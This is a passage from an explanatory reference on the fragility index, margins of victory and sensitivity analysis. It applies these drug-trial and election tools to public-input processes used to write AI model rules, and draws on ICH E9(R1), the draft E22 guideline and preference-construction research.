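By re-running its analysis, a developer learns whether a rule would still be accepted under a different assumption. It may also want to know how few people would have had to vote differently for the rule to be rejected. Medical researchers have a simple count of this kind called the fragility index, which is the smallest number of patients whose recorded outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant trial result to lose its significance.

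Versions of the idea go back to 1990. The version used today comes from Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*. It applies only to outcomes with two possible values, such as having a heart attack or not, so this version doesn't work for the 48-point scale in the AMX0035 trial.

### Counting on a small trial

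Walsh and colleagues imagine a trial with 100 patients on a drug and 100 on placebo.

| | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 1 | 99 |
| Placebo | 9 | 91 |

They use Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts because it needs no approximation. The analyst takes the ten heart attacks as given and works out how they would fall between the arms if the drug did nothing. The probability that exactly *k* of them fall in the drug arm is

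P(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × C(100, 10 − *k*) / C(200, 10)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This gives 0.00077 for no heart attacks in the drug arm and 0.00847 for one, which add up to 0.0092. A split at least this lopsided in the other direction is equally likely, so the p-value is twice that, or 0.018.

The analyst now changes one drug patient from "no heart attack" to "heart attack", so the drug arm has two heart attacks and the other arm has nine. With eleven heart attacks in total, the probabilities of zero, one and two in the drug arm add up to 0.029, and doubling that gives a p-value of 0.058. The result is no longer significant, so the fragility index is 1. If the p-value had stayed below 0.05, the analyst would have changed a second patient, then a third, always in the arm with fewer events.

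Walsh and colleagues compare this with a trial of 8,000 patients in which 200 on the drug and 250 on placebo have heart attacks. Its p-value is also about 0.02, but its index is 9. The invented heart-attack trial at the start of this reference, with 70 events against 100 in arms of 500, has an index of 6. The approximate z-test would give 7, so the index depends a little on the choice of test.

### How fragile published trials are

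Walsh and colleagues computed the index for 399 trials that five leading medical journals published between 2004 and 2010. The median trial had 682 patients and an index of 8. A quarter had an index of 3 or less. Forty had an index of zero because their results stopped being significant when the researchers replaced the original analysis with Fisher's test. Most of those forty had originally used methods that account for when each event happened, so their zeros reflect the change of method more than a shortage of patients.

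Large trials can have a low index too. LIMIT-2 tested intravenous magnesium in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks and found 24% fewer deaths, with a p-value of 0.04. Its fragility index was 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit from magnesium.

The most quoted finding is that the fragility index was smaller than the number of patients lost to follow-up in 53% of trials, or 162 of the 306 that clearly reported such losses. When Walsh and colleagues counted only losses in the arm where the index changes outcomes, the figure fell to 132 trials, or 43%.

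This comparison can make a trial's result look weaker than it is. The invented trial used earlier to explain tipping points has a fragility index of 6 and 20 missing patients, so it would count among the fragile 53%. Yet only a very implausible pattern of outcomes among those patients could overturn its result. An index below the number of missing patients is a good reason to run a tipping-point analysis, but it can't replace one.

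Other researchers have since reviewed the fragility index in many fields. Holek, Bdair and colleagues combined 24 such reviews in 2020 and found a mean index of 4. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*, from December 2025, covered 84 fragility studies in that specialty, and the median index across 18 of them was 3.

### Standing with regulators

The index is popular in journals but has no formal place in drug regulation. ICH E9(R1) doesn't mention it, and the FDA does not appear ever to have required a sponsor to report one. The European Medicines Agency works from the same ICH guideline, but it is less clear whether its reviewers have ever asked for the index.

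The FDA does care about the problem the index is meant to reveal. Its *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guideline, lists what can strengthen or weaken the evidence for a drug, including complete follow-up, prespecification, the assumptions behind the analysis, and how persuasive the results are clinically and statistically. The agency's statisticians assess robustness by checking the impact of unverifiable assumptions, according to *Office of Biostatistics*, the FDA's description of their work.

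The fragility index does not test assumptions of that kind. The analyst keeps the estimand and the estimator but alters the data, supposing that a patient observed to be well was in fact ill. A reviewer who suspects that patients left the trial because of side effects, or guessed which pill they had, cannot use the index to test that suspicion. The index therefore fits poorly under the ICH definition of a sensitivity analysis, though its supporters sometimes call it one.

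Researchers outside the agencies have computed the fragility index for trials behind drug approvals. The ASCO Post's *Fragility Analysis of Phase III Trials Supporting FDA Approval of Anticancer Drugs* reports Del Paggio and Tannock's analysis of 17 late-stage trials. The median index was 2, and 53% of the trials had an index of 2 or less. In 29% of the trials, the number of patients lost to follow-up exceeded the index. *Fragility of randomized trials supporting cancer drug approvals* (2021) extended the approach to FDA approvals for solid tumours between 2010 and 2019, using methods that account for when events occurred.

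The FDA has approved cancer drugs based on trials whose p-values would have risen above 0.05 if a couple of patients had had different outcomes. Those approvals weren't necessarily mistaken, because the agency also considers the trial's design and other evidence about the drug, and a p-value just above 0.05 is still evidence of benefit.

### Is it just the p-value again?

Statisticians have criticised the index from the start, and Potter (2020) did so in *Dismantling the Fragility Index*. Much of the argument is about whether the index adds anything to the p-value. The two are closely related in Walsh and colleagues' own data.

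| Reported p-value | Trials | Median fragility index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 186 | 3 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 168 | 11 |
| Below 0.001 | 45 | 26 |

The index also rises with the size of the trial. Holek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the median index and the median sample size across 22 reviews, but correlations between averages tend to be stronger than those between individual cases. Across Walsh and colleagues' individual trials, the index had a correlation of only 0.28 with sample size, compared with 0.64 with the number of events.

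It's debatable whether a trial should score worse for being small. In Walsh and colleagues' two examples, the small trial reached its p-value with a fall in heart attacks from nine to one, while the large trial needed a fall of only a fifth. Sponsors also have an ethical reason to enrol no more patients than they need, and a trial planned that way will often have a low fragility index even if the drug works.

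Baer, Gaudino and colleagues (2021) defend the index in *The Fragility Index Can Be Used For Sample Size Calculations*, but they accept that a high index is not conceptually different from a low p-value. They argue that doctors find a number of patients easier to grasp than a probability, and that sponsors could plan for a minimum index when they decide how many patients to enrol.

They use FAME, a trial that compared two ways of guiding the placement of stents in heart arteries, to show how many more patients a trial would need if a high fragility index were required. FAME's planners expected serious events in 14% of one group and 8% of the other, which called for about 850 patients. To have an even chance of an index above 10, the trial would have needed 987 patients, and for an index above 20 it would have needed 1,478. If the two methods were equally good, a trial of 987 patients would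 produce a p-value below 0.05 about 50 times in 1,000, but an index above 10 only about 3 times in 1,000. Requiring a high index therefore means requiring stronger evidence, which a regulator could also do by lowering the p-value threshold. The index's advantage is mostly in communication, which may still be useful given how often people misread p-values.

The index also depends on the arbitrary 0.05 threshold. A trial with a p-value of 0.049 has an index of at least 1, while one at 0.051 originally had no index, although the evidence is practically the same. Later researchers added a reverse index for results that missed significance, which counts the changes needed to reach it. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) puts both on one scale by giving the reverse index a minus sign. In one of its examples, 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 controls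 have an event, for a p-value of 0.49. If seven fewer controls had had an event, the p-value would have been 0.03, so the index is −7. This scale treats results on both sides of the threshold alike, but it still depends on where the threshold is set.

### Counting only likely changes

In the small trial with an index of 1, one more heart attack among the patients on the drug would have removed statistical significance. Only one in a hundred of those patients had a heart attack. The original index counts such an unlikely change the same as any other.

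*Fragility indices for only sufficiently likely modifications* (Baer, Gaudino and colleagues, 2021) proposes counting only changes whose probability is above a chosen minimum. Suppose the minimum is 5%. Based on the observed rates, a heart attack on the drug has a probability of 1%, so the analyst may no longer add one. But 91% of placebo patients had no heart attack, so the analyst may remove a heart attack from the placebo arm. Removing one leaves one heart attack against eight, with a p-value of 0.035, and removing another leaves one against seven, with a p-value of 0.065. The restricted index is therefore 2, so the trial still looks fragile even without improbable changes.

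*Hypothetical case replacement can be used to quantify the robustness* (2021) instead counts how many treated patients who did well would have to be replaced by hypothetical untreated patients to change the result. In the small trial, 9% of untreated patients have heart attacks, so it takes about eleven replacements to produce one extra heart attack. Eleven out of 100 is a fairer measure of the change required than one out of 100.

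Alexander and colleagues address a related complaint, that the index is always based on the most convenient patients. They ask how large a randomly chosen set of participants must be before more than half of such sets could reverse the result. In a study of 1,629 smokers, 24% of those who quit had died by 1992, compared with 18% of those who kept smoking, probably because of how long the quitters had smoked. The ordinary index was 6, and all six changes involved people who had quit and died, while the version for typical participants was 21. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that their version still lets the analyst choose the most damaging changes within each set.

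### The margin of victory

Voting theorists have a similar count for elections. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) defines the margin of victory as the smallest number of votes that must change to alter the outcome. If one candidate beats another by 60 votes to 40, the margin is 11, because ten switched votes would only produce a tie. In everyday usage, the margin would be 20.

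*How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (2012) shows that finding the margin is the same problem as finding the fewest voters someone would have to bribe to make the winner lose. A small margin can therefore be a sign that the result is vulnerable to manipulation as well as chance. The exact margin is very hard to compute for some voting rules, but *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) found that a random sample of votes can often give a good estimate.

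Switching a vote from one candidate to another changes the gap between them by two votes, while adding a vote changes it by one. Alexander and colleagues use the example of the 2000 US presidential election, in which 538 more votes for Al Gore in Florida would have made him president. If Bush voters had switched to Gore instead, 269 would have been enough. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015) calculates the smallest number of added or switched ballots that would change the result of an instant-runoff election, where voters rank the candidates and the weakest drop out in turn. The paper uses the number of added ballots to judge whether lost ballots could have changed a result. For a public-input process, added votes correspond to the missing votes in a tipping-point analysis, and switched votes correspond to the fragility index.

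The objection to the 0.05 line is that the evidence barely changes when a p-value moves from 0.049 to 0.051. That objection has less force in an election, where a candidate who falls one vote short loses the office. A developer's cut-off is more like the election, because a statement that falls just below it is left out of the model's training, however arbitrary the line may be.

### Three votes in group B

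The margin of victory is easy to compute for one statement in a process like Collective Constitutional AI. Suppose 92 of the 100 voters in group A and 42 of the 50 voters in group B agree with a statement. Its group-aware consensus, the product of the two rates, is 0.92 × 0.84 = 0.773, which is above the 2023 cut-off of 0.723.

| Votes switched in group B | Score from raw proportions | Score from smoothed rates |
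|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.773 | 0.754 |
| 1 | 0.754 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.719 |
| 3 | 0.718 | 0.701 |

On raw proportions, the statement would fall below the cut-off if three supporters in group B withheld their agreement. It would take six in group A because each voter there is a smaller share of the group.

The last column uses a common adjustment for small numbers of votes. The analyst adds one imaginary "agree" and one imaginary vote of another kind to each group, so the rate becomes (agree + 1) / (votes + 2). This prevents a statement with only three votes, all "agree", from scoring a perfect 1. It also lowers every high rate slightly, which here reduces the margin from three switched votes to two. A developer who plans to report the margin should therefore say beforehand whether it will use this adjustment.

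Besides those three voters, many other small sets could sink the statement by switching their votes, such as two voters in each group, or one in group B and four in group A. If someone picks five of the 150 voters at random, there is a 61% chance that switching some or all of their votes would sink the statement. By Alexander and colleagues' measure, the index for typical voters is therefore 5, only slightly above the minimum of 3. In the 2000 election the gap was much larger, because only Florida's voters could easily change the result. A typical set of registered Americans had to number about 30,000 before it contained 538 Floridians who had not voted for president.

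The likelihood of these switches is harder to estimate for votes than for heart attacks. The observed rate of non-agreement in group B is 16%, which would pass a minimum of 5% or 10%. But that rate describes differences between people. The likelihood of a switch depends on how often the same person would answer differently on another day, which a developer could estimate by showing some participants the same statement twice. If one in ten voters on each side in group B changed their answer, the statement would lose about four supporters and win over one opponent, which is enough to take it below 0.723.

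These counts keep the opinion groups fixed. That is reasonable in a drug trial, where a computer assigns each patient to an arm before treatment starts. Polis works out the groups from the votes, so switching a vote can also move the voter to another group. For this statement, the score is less sensitive to changes in group membership than to changes in votes. Even if all eight of group A's dissenters moved to group B, the score would be 0.724, and at least nine people would have to change groups to bring it below the cut-off. The result could be quite different for a statement that split the two groups more sharply.

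Restricting the changes matters more when people give ratings, as they do in CoVal. In the earlier example of a joke at a funeral, 60 people gave +2 and 40 gave -8, for a mean of -2. The mean turns positive if 12 of the 40 opponents switch to +10. If they can switch only to +2, the rating the supporters gave, it takes 21. The second count is the better one to report because the first assumes that strong opponents would come to rate the joke higher than any of its supporters did.

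### When the cut-off is a rank

The 2023 cut-off was a place in a ranking, so a statement would drop out only if another overtook it. If the best excluded statement had scored 0.715, the three switched votes in group B would have left the example statement at 0.718, still included. Removing it would have taken a fourth switched vote.

Changing votes on excluded statements can also change which statements are selected. Suppose the best excluded statement has the support of 85 out of 100 voters in group A and 42 out of 50 in group B, for a score of 0.714. If one more voter in group B supported it, its score would rise to 0.731, above that of the last selected statement. So the margin for the whole constitution could be a single vote, even if other selected statements are well above the cutoff.

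The gap was probably about that small. Roughly 137 statements scored between the median of 0.70 and the top score of 0.96, so the average gap between neighbouring scores was about 0.002. Surviving statements received an average of at most 139 votes, close to the 150 in the example. Switching one vote in a group of 50 moves a statement's score by nearly 0.02, enough to pass about ten others.

*Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017) suggests a more useful count, the number of votes that must change before a governing coalition loses its majority. The method finds the margin in each seat the coalition won, then adds up the smallest margins until it has covered enough seats to end the majority. In New South Wales, where 47 of 93 seats make a majority, a coalition with 50 seats would have to lose four, so the count is the sum of its four smallest margins.

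A developer could similarly report how many switched votes it would take to replace, say, six of the 95 ideas in a list of rules. The count would only be approximate. Each seat in a parliament has its own voters, but here, when one statement drops out, another replaces it and the cutoff changes for the rest. Several winning statements also sometimes expressed the same idea, so one of them could drop out without changing the constitution.

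Even an exact total would need careful interpretation. If each replacement took one or two votes, about a dozen votes out of more than 38,000 could change six of the ideas. But the statements changing places would have almost equal support, and any method of choosing exactly 95 ideas would face a close call at the cutoff. A few votes can change who becomes president, whereas in a constitution they would slightly change the model's list of rules, and how much that matters would depend on which rules were swapped. A developer would tell readers more by publishing the statements within two or three votes of the cutoff, on both sides, than by publishing one index for the whole list.

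### Votes that move together

The index is most useful for assessing accidents that affect people one at a time, such as a misread statement or a slip of the finger. Walsh and colleagues introduced it with trials they assumed to be at low risk of bias and treated systematic errors, such as those from poor blinding, as a separate matter.

Many possible problems with a public vote affect everyone at once. Suppose the example statement contains an appealing phrase, and a plainer wording would lose one in fifteen of its supporters in group B. The statement has 42 supporters there, so it would lose about three, which is just enough to make it fail.

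If the developer ran a vote a hundred times larger and got the same percentages, with 4,200 supporters among 5,000 voters in group B, the margin would rise from 3 votes to 271. But the plainer wording would still lose one supporter in fifteen, which is now 280 people, so the statement would still fall. A larger vote protects the result against scattered mistakes, but not against the effect of a phrase that every voter reads.

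The same applies to the other statements on offer. If participants never saw a milder version of a rule, they may have agreed with the strong version partly because they had no alternative. Switching votes one by one can't show how many would have preferred the milder version. To learn that, a developer has to change the wording or the options and ask people again.

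## Can a result be robust when there is no true answer?

If a developer asks the public again in milder words and gets a different answer, it has to decide whether the first answer was wrong. For a drug, "wrong" has a clear meaning because the drug's effect doesn't depend on how well anyone measures it. AMX0035 slowed the decline of ALS patients by some amount, possibly zero, so the larger PHOENIX trial could show that the first trial's result was misleading.

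The most basic objection to borrowing drug-trial rules for public input is that a collective preference may have no true value apart from the procedure that produced it. If two analyses of a trial give different answers for the same estimand, at least one is wrong. But when two ways of polling people about a chatbot give different results, perhaps neither is wrong, and it isn't obvious what a sensitivity analysis would test.

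The developers accept part of this. Huang and colleagues write that there was "no particular 'true' reference point" for the cut-off in Anthropic's 2023 process. They also describe a public's preferences for a model's behaviour as latent and probably contested, meaning that nobody can observe them directly and people probably define them in different ways. Hitzig and colleagues write that when participants are split over a prompt, there may be "no single stable target to predict under the chosen aggregation rule".

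The remark about the cut-off is less troubling than the one about preferences, since the 0.05 threshold in drug trials has no true value either. A person may have no settled view until someone asks her, and even if everyone has one, the group may have no view until someone picks a formula for combining individual views.

### People who make up their minds when asked

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences comes from gambling experiments. In a typical pair of bets, one gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The other gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average they pay almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. When people choose between them, many take the safer bet, but when the same people price each bet, many put the higher price on the riskier one.

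In the first experiment in Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), 127 of the 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the largest prize and don't adjust far enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. If so, the question of which bet a person really prefers has no answer until someone specifies how to ask it. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that this is common, and that people often work out a preference while answering.

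Participants in OpenAI's 2025 study both ranked responses and rated criteria. If ranking and rating draw attention to different things, the same person could favour one response in her ranking and another in her ratings without making a mistake in either.

Political scientists have a related worry about surveys. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse suggested that many respondents had no real opinion and picked an answer on the spot. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

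His figure has more than one explanation. We would see it if 30% of people held firm opinions and the other 70% tossed a coin, because 30% plus half of 70% is 65%. We would also see it if everyone held a firm opinion but about 23% of answers came out wrong each time, through misreading or vague questions. Two interviews aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Christopher Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), attributed most of the inconsistency to the questions. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that people's opinions look far more stable when researchers average many questions on a subject. They took this as evidence that voters do hold views but single questions measure them badly.

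John Zaller and Stanley Feldman took a position between these two in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people hold a mixture of considerations on any subject, some for and some against, and answer from whichever come to mind when asked. A woman who worries about both censorship and teenagers' safety might agree with a rule on self-harm on seven days out of ten. She has no fixed answer, but she has this mixture of concerns before anyone asks her.

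The reasons people give may not reveal their real preferences. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested how far such reasons can be trusted in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). Participants filled in a paper survey of moral opinions, and a trick in the form reversed the meaning of two statements they had answered. When the researchers asked them to discuss their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. OpenAI checked some of its proposed amendments to the Model Spec against the written reasons its own participants gave for their rankings. Those reasons show how people were prepared to defend a ranking, which may differ from what led them to it.

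### Three voting rules, three winners

Suppose 100 people, each with a settled view, rank three ways for a chatbot to handle a question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Answer plainly | Answer with a warning | Refuse |
| 35 | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer plainly |
| 25 | Answer with a warning | Refuse | Answer plainly |

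If the option with the most first choices wins, the chatbot answers plainly, because 40 people chose that first. If the option with the fewest first choices drops out and the other two go to a runoff, refusal wins by 60 to 40, because the 25 people who wanted a warning prefer refusal to a plain answer. If each option faces each of the others, the warning wins, because it beats a plain answer by 60 to 40 and refusal by 65 to 35.

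William Riker based *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) on this kind of result. He argued that an outcome depends on the voting rule as well as the voters, and that no rule is uniquely fair, so nobody can call the outcome the will of the people. He also argued that politicians can manipulate outcomes, for instance by introducing a new issue that splits a majority. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie reexamined and disputed Riker's historical cases, arguing that voting rules rarely conflict this badly in practice. The mathematics isn't in dispute, so its importance depends on how often real opinions divide in this way.

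The three rules can also agree. Suppose that ten of the people who wanted a plain answer and ten of those who wanted a refusal now put the warning first. The warning then has 45 first choices, against 30 and 25 for the other two options. It also wins the runoff by 70 to 30 and beats each of the other options head to head. A critic could not attribute this result to the choice among the three rules.

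ICH E9(R1) gives little weight to this kind of check, because a different formula answers a different question. The check should count for more in public input, where a developer can rarely show that its formula is the only reasonable one. The developer doesn't have to settle which formula is best if a principle wins under every formula that people seriously defend. But if the principle wins under only one, the developer has to defend that formula in public, and collecting more data won't justify the choice.

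### A chosen question can still have an answer

A drug trial's true answer is less fixed than the objection implies, because an ICH estimand is also a choice. In the painkiller trial, the woman who took rescue tablets counted as a 3, a 6 or a failure depending on the sponsor's strategy, and the guideline doesn't define any of these as her true result. A drug has one effect for each well-defined comparison. Once the sponsor has chosen a comparison, however, the effect has a value that the trial can get wrong.

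A collective-input process can define its estimand in the same way, for example as the share of US adults who would vote "agree" if shown a particular statement this month. This share exists even if people make up their minds only when they see the statement. Just as a sugar lump is soluble before anyone puts it in water, someone who never saw the statement can be a person who would have agreed with it. Analyses of missing votes therefore still make sense, because they are about how the people who didn't vote would have voted.

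But this reply only shows that there is a true answer for one wording, one month and one way of answering. A developer needs more than that, because it will train a model to apply the principle in conversations that no participant imagined. If the developer ties the estimand more tightly to its own procedure, it can be more certain that the estimand has a value, but other people have less reason to care what that value is.

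One solution is to define the estimand more broadly, as the average agreement across several faithful wordings or several days. This fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which a person has a tendency to agree rather than a fixed answer. If the estimand covers several wordings, asking again with a different wording becomes a sensitivity analysis. A statement fails this analysis if its support falls from 85% to 60% when it is fairly paraphrased.

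Huang and colleagues also describe an approach that needs no true answer. They draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 that the aim should be to find principles people widely regard as fair, not to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. In his view, the process should give no party an arbitrary advantage, and people may then accept the outcome even if they disagree with it. The constitution would be a little like the result of a fair lottery, which has no independent right answer to compare it with.

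Sensitivity analysis still matters even if fairness is the only goal. Three people merged the duplicate statements in 2023. If three others following the same instructions would have produced a noticeably different constitution, the first three had an influence over the model that no participant gave them. A re-analysis can detect this without assuming that either constitution is correct.

### Asking the same person again

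Developers can also check whether people give the same answers over time. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this for the kind of survey that researchers use to build ethical AI tools. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. In controversial scenarios, they changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, though this varied widely between people. Changes were more common when people took longer to answer or found the decision difficult.

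The answers were much more stable than coin tosses would be, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Converse. But the unstable answers were concentrated in difficult cases, which are mostly what developers consult the public about. The study also covered only one topic over two weeks, whereas a constitution may guide a model for much longer.

Even modest inconsistency can distort a public vote. Suppose that 85% of each of two groups would usually agree with a statement, but one vote in ten is the opposite of the voter's usual view. The recorded agreement is then 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%. The group-aware consensus, which multiplies the two groups' rates, falls from 0.72 to 0.61. Random slips like these pull every rate towards 50%. Adding voters wouldn't help, because it would only measure the lower rate more precisely. Slips are probably more common on difficult subjects,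 so a statement could drop out of a constitution because people found it hard to judge, even if few of them opposed it.

A developer can correct for this if it asks some questions twice. When one vote in ten is a slip, two votes by the same person on the same question differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). From that 18%, an analyst can work out the slip rate and then the original 85%. This assumes that a person's slips are independent between the two votes. If participants remember and repeat their first answers, the developer will underestimate the slip rate.

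A retest in the same format misses some of what worried Slovic. In a preference reversal, people reliably choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. They would give the same answers in a retest of either task, so the conflict appears only when researchers compare the two. OpenAI has data for such a comparison because its participants gave both rankings and ratings. Scores built from the ratings matched the crowd's own ranking on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. People may have ranked and rated by different standards, but missing criteria or a poor scoring formula would also lower the agreement. An analyst could learn more by comparing each participant's ratings with that person's own ranking.

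OpenAI does use the phrase "ground truth" about its amendments to the Model Spec, but in a modest sense. It says that getting the ground truth would mean asking people directly about the proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour. This would be a retest in a different format, because participants who had judged particular responses would now judge a rule inferred from those judgments. OpenAI also notes that participants judged each difference in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and thinks they may need more context and time to deliberate. If their views shift with more time, the developer would have to say beforehand whether it wants their first reaction or their considered one.

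### A prediction that could have failed

A preference that existed only at the moment of asking would not help predict what other people want from other responses. Hitzig and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's CoVal dataset could be used to make such predictions. They ran a new study because CoVal's participants had written their criteria after seeing the original responses, so a test on those responses would have been too easy.

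The new study had 982 participants and covered 140 prompts. Of the participants, 685 had taken part before and saw only prompts they already knew. The other 297 came from 31 countries and had seen neither the prompts nor the criteria. For each prompt, participants ranked three responses. The first was the crowd's earlier favourite. The second was that favourite after a language model had rewritten it up to three times, incorporating one more criterion each time. The third was the favourite after the same number of rewrites by the model, aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. Including the third response was a good decision, because people might have preferred any polished rewrite to the original.

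When CoVal's score favoured one response over another, individual participants agreed a little over 60% of the time. This held for the full and condensed versions of the criteria, and for new and returning participants. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often. The full version put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the condensed version 76%.

The first figure is lower than the second, but the two are consistent. Suppose every pair of responses divides people 70 to 30. A score can give only one answer per pair, so it could match at most 70% of individual judgments. A score that picked the majority's favourite in 75% of pairs would match 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of them. In this simplified example, disagreement among people accounts for 30 of the 40 points between this result and 100%, and the score's mistakes account for the other 10. Two randomly chosen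 people would agree with each other only 58% of the time.

The scores also predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance when two responses had similar scores, but much better when the difference was large. A developer could therefore set a minimum difference beforehand and treat two models as tied if their scores are closer than that.

The test is evidence because it could have failed. If the criteria had recorded only passing reactions to the first set of responses, they probably wouldn't have predicted the choices of 297 newcomers. Some part of people's preferences in these cases evidently lasts beyond one sitting and is shared between people.

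The study provides much less evidence about the formula. The full and condensed versions use very different formulas and did equally well, so the results give no reason to prefer either. The crowd ranking used as their target also came from a formula, and combining people's rankings differently might have produced a different target. If participants in both studies shared a habit, such as preferring answers with long lists, that would also help the score match the crowd ranking. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training a model towards the score could encourage wordy responses that satisfy the criteria only superficially.

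A successful prediction also doesn't show that a model ought to do what the crowd prefers. Hitzig and colleagues say that a higher score isn't always better, because some criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom. They scored five models from the GPT-5 family, and an internal version that complies more readily with harmful requests came last. That result is mildly reassuring about this crowd, but only if we already have a view about what is harmful.

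### How drug regulators study preferences

Drug regulators face some of the same difficulties when they ask patients what they want. A trial can measure how much weight patients lose with an implant and how often they need a second operation, but it can't show whether the weight loss is worth the operation. Researchers use patient preference studies to try to find out. In one common method, the discrete choice experiment, patients choose repeatedly between invented treatments with different benefits and risks, and the analyst infers from their choices how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

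The FDA used such a study in January 2015, when it approved the Maestro Rechargeable System, an implant that treats obesity by sending electrical pulses to a nerve between the brain and the stomach. In a trial of 233 patients, those with a working implant lost 8.5% more of their excess weight over a year than those whose implant stayed switched off. The trial missed its main endpoint, which was a difference of at least 10%. In announcing the approval, the FDA said it had considered a survey it sponsored, which found that a group of patients would accept the implant's risks for the expected weight loss. It also cited its advisers' view that the benefits outweighed the risks. The advisers had found the 18-month data supportive. It isn't known whether the FDA would have approved the implant without the survey.

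The survey provided a judgment about how much effect is enough, which the trial could not provide. The original goal of 10% was also such a judgment, but it was not based on asking patients.

Mondaq's *FDA Presses Forward On Incorporating Patient Preferences In Device Decision Making* reports that a final guidance of 30 March 2026 replaced the FDA's 2016 guidance on patient preference information for devices. Companies may still choose whether to submit such information.

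For drugs, ICH is writing a separate guideline, E22. ICH endorsed a draft for public consultation on 19 November 2025, and the FDA issued the US version, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, in February 2026, marked "Not for implementation". The guideline was still in progress in June, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*. ISPOR's *ICH E22*, a conference programme note, gives 2027 as the expected date of the final version, so the details could still change.

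The E22 draft covers only stated preferences, which people express in surveys or interviews about hypothetical situations. It leaves out revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. Votes on Polis and ratings in CoVal are also stated preferences, so E22 deals with much the same kind of evidence as a collective-input process.

### Checking the answers

Under the draft, researchers write an analysis plan in advance. The plan covers which participants to include, how to handle missing answers, which subgroups to compare and how to choose between statistical models. It also includes sensitivity analyses, which the draft describes in nearly the same terms as E9(R1). Most of the rest concerns whether people understood the questions and answered carefully.

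It suggests checking responses with a dominated choice, in which one option is worse in every respect. A survey might offer one implant that takes off 15 kilograms with a 5% risk of a second operation, and another that takes off 10 kilograms with a 10% risk. Someone who picks the second may not be reading the question. Researchers can also ask for the same fact in two ways, such as age and year of birth, or record how fast people finish. They should look for people who ignore one feature of the treatments throughout, and for fraudulent responses, including those from AI-generated participants.

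They should also look for inconsistent answers from the same participant. The draft doesn't name a method, but the simplest is to show the same pair again several questions later.

No single check identifies careless people reliably. If 100 of 1,000 participants click at random, a dominated choice between two options catches about 50 of them, and the other 50 stay in the data. A careful patient may also fail, perhaps because she suspects that the greater weight loss is dangerous in some way the survey hasn't mentioned. Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere warned in *Deleting 'Irrational' Responses from Discrete Choice Experiments* (2006) that researchers who remove such answers may be imposing preferences instead of investigating them.

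The FDA draft likewise warns that most checks can't settle by themselves which responses to remove. If researchers remove some, they should also report the results with those responses included. This rule is easy to follow, and it matters most when the researchers have an interest in the outcome, because it shows readers how much the results depended on the researchers' view of what counts as a sensible answer.

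These checks would transfer easily to public input. A developer could include two opposed statements in a vote, such as "The AI should share its opinions when asked" and "The AI should keep its opinions to itself". People who agree with both are probably either not reading or agreeing with almost anything that sounds reasonable, so their number gives a rough measure of automatic agreement. In a study like OpenAI's, the developer could repeat a prompt with the four responses in a different order. Dominated choices are harder to construct, because prompts about values rarely have a response that is plainly worse for everyone, but adding an obvious factual mistake to a copy of one response would usually work.

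### Would E22 suit public input better than E9(R1)?

Each guideline covers something that the other leaves open.

| Problem in public input | ICH E9(R1) | Draft ICH E22 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what the study estimates | An estimand with set parts | Research questions, with no set parts |
| Wording and order effects | Not its subject | Researchers pretest the questions and try to reduce bias |
| Careless or inconsistent answers | Not its subject | Planned checks, and results with removed answers put back |
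| Doubtful assumptions | Detailed rules for sensitivity analysis | A brief, general request for sensitivity analysis |
| People who want different things | A summary across the population | A description of the spread, with planned subgroups |
| Choosing one rule for everyone | No guidance | No guidance |

E22 is the better guide to collecting answers. It recommends testing questions on a few people who think aloud as they respond. Such a test might have shown Anthropic's researchers what people meant by "scary". The draft also warns about anchoring, where something in the question suggests an answer. Hitzig and colleagues say their ready-made criteria may have had this effect.

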